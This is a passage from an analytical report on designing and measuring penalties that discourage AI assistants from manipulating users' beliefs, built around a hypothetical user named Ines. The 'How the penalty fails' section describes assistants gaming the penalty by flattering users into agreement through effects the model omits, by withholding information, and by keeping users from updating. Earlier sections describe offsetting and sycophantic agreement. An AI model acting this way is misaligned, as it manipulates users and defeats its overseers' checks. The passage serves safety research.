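The model's prediction was too high over longer periods. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 15 per cent of its initial size. One fix is to let the "lasting" half of a shift fade too, with a half-life of about 170 days. This leaves 44 per cent of the initial shift after one month and 15 per cent after ten. For an initial shift of 10 points, the fix lowers the total over 60 days only from 314 point-days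 to 281, but it lowers the total over a year from 1,839 to 964. The builder needs it only if the penalty covers more than a few months.

None of these follow-ups measures what happens when the conversations continue. Suppose Ines has 14 conversations about fasting, each with 37 new claims in its favour, and the effects don't fade. If the curve for claims applies to the running total, the first conversation moves her attitude by about 14 points and the other 13 together add about 10. If the curve starts again with each conversation, the 14 conversations add up to 195 points on a 100-point scale. *Talk2AI* (2026) is closer to Ines's situation than these experiments because it is a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns, with persuasion measured after each session.

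The participants differ from Ines in other ways too. They were paid to take part, and in the 2026 study they spent a median of 14 minutes on one political issue. Few people would do that otherwise, so the results may overstate the effect of an ordinary conversation. But the voters in Rand's experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Ines has no such warning. She has also had six weeks to decide how far she trusts the assistant, whereas the human and AI persuaders were strangers to their listeners. Some of these differences may make the experiments overstate the effect on Ines, and others may make them understate it. Nobody knows which matter more.

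The assistant also has a different aim from the models in the experiments, which argued for a fixed position and so moved people with opposite views towards the same side. An assistant trained on approval may instead agree with each user, so the average shift in a persuasion experiment is little help in predicting how far agreement would move that user.

The builder also can't assume that a change in attitude leads to a change in behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two effects can be uncorrelated and that information-heavy conversations are less effective at getting people to act. In their own donation experiment, they told the AI to explain what a gift to Save the Children would achieve. The AI raised donations by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for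 professional canvassers. A model fitted to Ines's attitude to fasting therefore can't predict whether she will buy a subscription.

The developer can run the missing experiment by randomly assigning consenting users to two versions of the assistant for six weeks and asking about their beliefs, attitudes and choices in the first, third and sixth weeks. Before the results arrive, the developer writes down what the model predicts for each of those weeks. If the model is right in the first week and wrong in the sixth, the developer should keep the updating rule and refit how shifts accumulate and fade. The developer should also question some users only in the sixth week, because stating an opinion of fasting three times may itself change that opinion.

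## Computing the penalty

A user model that has passed such checks predicts how Ines's belief will change under any policy. The developer still has to decide which changes to penalize, and this decision can affect what the assistant learns even if every constant in the model is right.

Suppose Ines has met the claim that fasting lengthens life once before and gives it a probability of 0.30. Policy A describes one sound trial, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. Policy B repeats the claim twice without giving a reason. With an inference slope of 0.5, A adds 0.55 to her log-odds, which raises her probability by 13 points to 0.43. (The example leaves out the 5 or so points that A's own mention of the claim would add through familiarity.) In the repetition experiments, a first encounter with a claim raised truth ratings by 0.08 on average. The repetition term gives two repeats of a claim she has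 met once the same effect, so B raises the average user's probability by 8 points to 0.38.

The figure for B assumes that truth ratings are probabilities. An answer of 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 converts to 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the person may only mean that the claim is more likely true than false. If one point of probability becomes two points of rating, B moves people's probabilities by 4 points. A's figure doesn't have this problem, because the participants in the card experiments stated probabilities. The developer can test the assumption by asking some users for both a rating and a probability. The ratings were also mostly near the middle of the scale, which matters a little because the same effect, converted to log-odds and applied at 0.30, is 7 points.

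### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the initial state, which *Low impact agency* (2023) defines as the state of the world when the agent was first turned on. But the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the resulting problem, called interference, with a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish, but a penalty based on the initial state leads it to take the dish off the belt so that nobody eats it. Similarly, if newspaper reports of a new trial would take Ines to 0.45, the penalty is 15 points for an assistant that leaves her alone and zero for one that talks her back down to 0.30.

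An inaction baseline avoids interference because it uses the state Ines would have reached if the assistant had done nothing, but it can cause what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Because the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back to lower its penalty. An assistant could similarly explain a trial to Ines, collect her thumbs-up, and then cast doubt on the trial to bring her back to 0.30.

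Krakovna and colleagues prefer a stepwise baseline, which compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. It penalizes each change only once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. To catch delayed effects, the developer simulates what would happen after each option if the agent then did nothing more.

One serious drawback of the stepwise baseline for an assistant is that it discourages corrections. If the assistant misreports a trial and moves Ines 10 points, then corrects itself and moves her back, the total penalty is 20 points, compared with 10 for leaving the mistake alone. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues more generally that undoing an effect is desirable unless the effect is part of the task, and that the stepwise baseline doesn't distinguish between these cases.

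A penalty applied only once also becomes too weak over long periods. Suppose the developer applies a single penalty of 0.50 for converting Ines, and the conversion raises her approval by 0.10 in every later conversation. After five conversations, the added approval has offset the penalty. If the developer instead applies the 0.50 penalty in every conversation for as long as the shift lasts, the added approval never offsets it. The inaction baseline from the start of the six weeks is therefore better for this purpose, provided that the penalty doesn't give the assistant a reason to undo useful explanations.

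But doing nothing can also be harmful. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the example of an agent driving on a highway, where inaction probably causes a crash. If Ines takes insulin and asks whether she can skip meals, not answering could be dangerous too. Kanwal and Tran note that a no-intervention baseline is insufficient when a person's current path already involves harm, such as addiction. They suggest that in education the right comparison may be a human tutor. For Ines, the developer could use replies written by dietitians as the trusted policy, and penalize the assistant for leaving her in a different state than those replies would.

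### A recommender trained with a penalty

In the recommender study, Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty with two baselines. One was the user's initial preferences. The other was meant to represent how preferences would change naturally. Ideally, that would mean observing users who could see and take in all the available content, but nobody has data on such users, so Carroll and colleagues used the preferences that people would develop with a recommender that picks items at random. (A chat assistant that gave random replies would be useless as a baseline. The nearest equivalent is to choose at random among competent replies that take different positions.)

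They scored the items each recommender chose in three ways: by the users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences a random recommender would have induced. The last two sets of preferences are baselines, and the distance from each is the first score minus the score by that baseline. The penalized recommenders learned to maximize the sum of the three scores, which is equivalent to maximizing the first score minus a third of each distance.

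| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random policy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next choice only, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For these results, Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the recommenders with oracle access to the simulated users' true dynamics. The penalty raised the long-run recommender's sum from 6.33 to 16.05. Some rise was to be expected, since the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum. The drop in its score by current preferences, from 7.49 to 5.28, is more informative. This is a fall of 30 per cent, which is more than the "slightly lower engagement" that Carroll and colleagues describe, and it left the score below that of the unpenalized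 recommender that considers only the next choice.

Their distance can also be negative. For the penalized long-run recommender, the distance from initial preferences is 5.28 − 6.21 = −0.93, so the penalty becomes a bonus for showing users things their earlier selves would have liked more than they do now. A developer who wants to discourage movement in every direction needs an absolute distance between states of mind, like the differences in belief used for Ines.

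In practice, nobody has oracle access. When Carroll and colleagues trained the long-run recommenders on a learned user model instead, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, so the penalty still worked. The learned model's estimates of these sums were 7.17 and 15.15, which ranked the two recommenders correctly but greatly understated how bad the unpenalized one was. A developer who used such a model to decide whether a recommender was safe to release could have been badly misled.

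All these numbers depend on the economic theory behind the simulated users, in which people move towards tastes they expect to be easy to satisfy. Its originators use it to explain things like conformism and sour grapes, in which people come to dislike what they can't have. Curmei and colleagues question its relevance to recommenders. They also point out that an explicit psychological model would have shown which settings make such users behave as if they were subject to mere exposure or some other known effect.

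Their objection is right about the numbers, and Carroll and colleagues themselves say they can't guarantee the same results with real users. The study does show that a learner can respond to a penalty calculated from a user model, but it gives no reason to expect a 30 per cent loss of engagement, or any other particular figure, in a real product.

### Later work on which preferences should count

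In the 2024 paper with the conspiracy example, Carroll and two of the same colleagues asked which version of a person the system should serve. They assumed that the developer knows exactly how people change, rather than trying to make the simulated users more realistic. They compared eight possible objectives, including the person's initial preferences, their final preferences, and the preferences they would have developed without the system. Each objective either rewards undesirable influence in some situations or is so restrictive that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy.

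The example of Derek is a problem for both baselines in the recommender study. Derek most wants to be a poet, though a poet's life wouldn't make him happy, and he won't pursue it unless his AI assistant encourages him. According to his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into it. The preferences he would have had without the assistant give the same result, because he would still have wanted to be a poet. Yet he hates being a poet once he becomes one, so a score based on earlier preferences can reward a system for changing someone if the change leads to what the person wanted before.

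Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule, under which a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person the system could produce considers it at least as good as doing nothing. In the conspiracy example, only doing nothing passes, because the original Bob and the converted Bob want opposite things. Kanwal and Tran think this rule would recommend inaction in many real cases. They would rather combine several limits, including limits on the size of the influence and on factual error, and set stricter requirements for systems with more influence.

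The choice is easier for Ines's belief about fasting than for Derek's career. The developer can compare a belief about a matter of fact with the evidence, and doesn't have to decide which version of Ines has the right values.

### Penalizing only what the evidence does not warrant

Another possible baseline is what a well-informed user would believe given the evidence. A Bayesian who starts at 0.30 and learns of the trial in policy A would move to 0.56. Policy B contains no new evidence, so a Bayesian would stay at 0.30.

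There are two ways to use this. The developer can measure how far Ines is from the informed belief of 0.56, whatever the assistant has told her. Or the developer can work out, for each policy, the belief w that its own messages warrant, and leave any movement from x₀ towards w unpenalized:

excess shift = distance from x to the nearest point between x₀ and w

For policy A, the penalty is zero for any belief from 0.30 to 0.56. For policy B, w equals x₀, so any change in her belief incurs a penalty. The table gives the penalty in points under each baseline, assuming that nothing else would change her belief and that a dietitian's reply would move it to 0.35.

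| Baseline | Say nothing | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state, or inaction | 0 | 13 | 8 |
| Trusted policy (dietitian's reply) | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Well-informed user | 26 | 14 | 18 |
| Excess over what the messages warrant | 0 | 0 | 8 |

A penalty on any shift is larger for policy A, which gives a reason, than for policy B, which doesn't. Adding up the shifts over time makes this problem worse, because the effects of B's repetition fade faster. If half of A's effect lasts, the total over 30 days is about 207 point-days for A and 86 for B.

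Under the well-informed baseline in the third row, A scores better than B, but B also scores better than saying nothing, because the repetition happens to push Ines towards the informed belief. An assistant trained with this penalty could learn to repeat true claims until people believe them. Kanwal and Tran's rule that a system must not increase factual error also allows B, since B reduces Ines's error from 26 points to 18. Only the excess penalty in the last row singles out B.

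Changing the weight β can't fix a penalty that applies to every shift. Suppose Ines's approval is 0.70 for a reply that avoids the question, 0.80 for A and 0.85 for B, which is shorter and more cheerful. With this penalty, B scores higher than A at every value of β, because it gets more approval and produces a smaller shift. When β is above about 1.9, avoiding the question scores higher than both. With the excess penalty, A scores highest at any β above 0.63.

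Krakovna and colleagues offer a similar choice. Their relative reachability measure penalizes an agent only for making states of the world harder to reach, while another measure also penalizes making them easier to reach. Lindner and colleagues argue that some judgment of this kind is unavoidable, since an impact can be negative, neutral or positive and its size alone doesn't show which.

The excess penalty also has loopholes. People respond to evidence less than a Bayesian would, so A leaves a gap between 0.43 and 0.56. An assistant could describe the trial, mention the claim four times, and take Ines to 0.55 without any penalty, although 13 points of the shift come from repetition. To close this loophole, the developer can run the user model once with all its terms and once with only the evidence, and penalize the difference. The penalty is then 13 points for the four mentions and about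 5 for A's single mention. The developer may want to waive the penalty for a single mention because nobody can argue for a claim without stating it.

Selective evidence is a bigger problem. Suppose a second, equally sound trial found no benefit and has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. A Bayesian who saw both trials would end at 0.30. If the developer calculates w only from what the assistant said, policy A still gets no penalty, even though it omits one of the trials. If w comes from both trials, A's penalty is 13 points and a reply that describes both has none. The developer should therefore base the warranted belief on all the important evidence, including what the assistant left out.

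Someone then has to compile and grade that evidence, which is feasible for common health questions but not for everything people ask. Where experts disagree, the developer can use a range, such as 0.20 to 0.45, and penalize only movement that takes Ines out of the range or further from it. Attitudes and preferences may have no warranted value. Kanwal and Tran likewise limit their rule on error to matters of fact and exclude moral disagreement. For Ines's liking of a fasting app, the developer has to use inaction or a trusted policy instead.

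### Counting the users who move most

The calculation so far uses B's effect on the average user. If users' shifts instead follow a bell curve with the mean (0.08) and standard deviation (0.10) from the repetition experiments, the average absolute shift is about 0.10, and the most affected 5 per cent of users shift by 0.24 or more.

The effect of policy A also varies among users. Suppose a third of users ignore the trial, as some participants in the card experiments ignored signals, and the rest have a slope of 0.75, which keeps the average slope at 0.5. The users who respond then move 19 points. The table compares the policies on several measures, in points.

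| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 13 | 8 |
| Average absolute shift | 13 | 10 |
| Shift exceeded by 5 per cent of users | 19 (the maximum) | 24 |
| Average shift of the most affected 5 per cent | 19 | 29 |
| Average excess shift | 0 | 10 |

Even under a penalty on any shift, B becomes the worse policy when the developer looks at the most affected users. The bell curve is doubtful because it includes people whose belief falls after repetition. A skewed distribution with the same mean and standard deviation but no negative effects has an average absolute shift of 8 points, and its most affected 5 per cent move 28 points or more. The shape of the distribution has little effect on the average and a larger effect on the extremes.

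An upper quantile is the value that only a small share of users exceed, such as the 24 points above. A developer should use one alongside the average when large shifts do disproportionate harm or when the assistant can detect who is easy to influence. Moving each of a hundred users by 1 point is probably harmless, but moving only one of them by 100 points gives the same average and may lead her to stop taking her medicine.

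A quantile can miss a small group, such as the exploitable users in the simulation by Williams and colleagues. If an assistant shifts 2 per cent of its users from 0.30 to 0.76 and leaves the rest unchanged, the 95th percentile of the shifts is zero. The average shift among the most affected 5 per cent is 0.18, so this average is the safer measure. But it needs more simulated users, since a simulation of 1,000 people has only 50 in that group.

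### When a ranking can be trusted

An error in the inference slope affects every user, so uncertainty about the model has to be simulated separately from differences between users. The developer should draw one set of constants from their intervals, simulate the whole population with that set under each policy, and repeat this many times. Effects graded as usable only as bounds get their worst plausible value each time.

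Policy A moves Ines by 6 to 32 points as the slope goes from 0.25 to 1.23, and policy B moves her by 0 to 21 points over the full range for the repetition effect. If the developer draws both constants uniformly from their ranges, a penalty on any shift is higher for A in about 80 per cent of the draws and higher for B in the rest, so the ranking isn't reliable. If B moves her by exactly 8 points, the ranking reverses when the slope falls below 0.33, which is within its range.

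B has the higher excess penalty in about 96 per cent of the draws. A has no excess at any slope up to 1, and B has some whenever repetition has any effect. A's excess can be larger only if people overreact to evidence and repetition barely affects them. This ranking holds because it depends mainly on the signs of the two effects, which are better established than their sizes.

Two policies' ranges can overlap even when their ranking is certain. A policy that describes a weaker trial, with a likelihood ratio of 2, moves Ines by 4 to 20 points, which overlaps with A's 6 to 32. But both ranges depend on the same slope, and A moves her further at every slope. The developer has to compare policies within each draw, because comparing their separate intervals would hide this.

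If a ranking reverses in many draws, the developer should find the constant responsible and measure it on the assistant's own users. An experiment that showed a slope above 0.33 would settle the earlier comparison for a repetition effect of 8 points, whatever else remained unknown. Until then, the developer can base the penalty on an upper quantile across the draws, such as the value exceeded in only 5 per cent of them. This makes sense when missing a real influence would be worse than blocking a harmless reply.

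With a penalty on any shift, however, using an upper quantile makes the assistant more likely to stay silent. It could raise the penalty for A's sound argument from 13 points to nearly 30, just because nobody knows exactly how people respond to arguments. With the excess penalty, A's worst case is only 6 points, compared with 21 for B. A developer who first exempts the shifts that evidence warrants can therefore be cautious about the constants while penalising sound arguments much less.

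### How the penalty fails

*The assistant exploits effects that the model omits.* Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) argue in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* that any model of a complex setting is incomplete, whether hand-written or learned. If compliments make people more persuadable but the user model has no term for them, the assistant can gain approval by flattering Ines into agreement while the predicted shift stays low.

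A growing gap between predicted and measured shifts is the main sign that the assistant has moved from influence that the model covers to influence that it doesn't. For example, the predicted shift might fall from 10 points to 4 during training, while surveys of randomly chosen users show a rise from 10 to 12. The developer should check for this several times during training, because the model would look accurate in a single check at the start. The developer can also look for habits that become much more common as the penalty takes effect, such as compliments or questions that lead users to argue for something, and consider adding a term for each.

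*The assistant withholds useful information.* Lindner and colleagues describe an incentive for inaction in settings where ordinary actions have large and unpredictable consequences. If the penalty's weight is high, the agent does nothing, and if the developer lowers the weight enough to allow normal work, the penalty no longer prevents harmful side effects. Conversation is such a setting, because almost any informative answer changes what somebody believes.

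Shorter answers, fewer references to research and more advice to ask a professional are signs that the penalty is suppressing information, though each can have other causes. A better test is to ask users factual questions with well-established answers. If people who talked with the penalized assistant know less than people who talked with an earlier version, the penalty is suppressing information. In that case, the developer should check whether the model treats justified changes of mind as harm. This check should come before lowering β, because a lower β would also permit more manipulation.

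*The assistant keeps users from changing on their own.* This happens most easily with an initial-state baseline, but it can also happen if the model underestimates how much Ines would learn elsewhere. If newspapers would actually move her to 0.45 but the model predicts 0.32, the assistant incurs a smaller penalty by playing down the newspapers' reports. Carroll and colleagues warn that a system that minimizes the distance from initial preferences would actively try to keep people's preferences static.

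The developer can detect it by comparing how users and non-users respond to the same news. If a major new trial shifts non-users' views by 10 points and those of otherwise similar users by 3, the assistant may be keeping users from changing their views. The comparison needs random assignment, because people who choose to use an assistant may differ from those who don't. Randomly assigning some people to go without the assistant for a few months would meet this need and also give a direct estimate of the inaction baseline.

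Resetting the baseline can hide a slow drift. If the developer measures each release against users' beliefs on the day it comes out, six releases that each move people 5 points will all look mild, though together they have moved people 30 points. Asking users again what they want doesn't solve this because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, someone whom a system has already changed may ask it to continue. The developer has to keep the original baseline, or at least keep a group of users on the original version.

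A different approach removes the assistant's reason to change people instead of penalizing the change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) proposes training an agent so that it doesn't use a "delicate" part of the world as a means to its ends. In the paper's toy example, a person stands on a short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The alternative agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the longer route.

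For Ines, the developer would reward each reply with the approval she would give if her belief had followed its baseline course. Converting her in the first week would then not increase the reward in the sixth. The developer would still need a user model to predict both the baseline belief and the resulting approval. She would also still need a penalty for shifts that the assistant causes by accident, since an assistant that habitually repeats a claim would keep repeating it. But the penalty would no longer have to outweigh a reward for manipulation, and errors in the user model's constants would do less damage.
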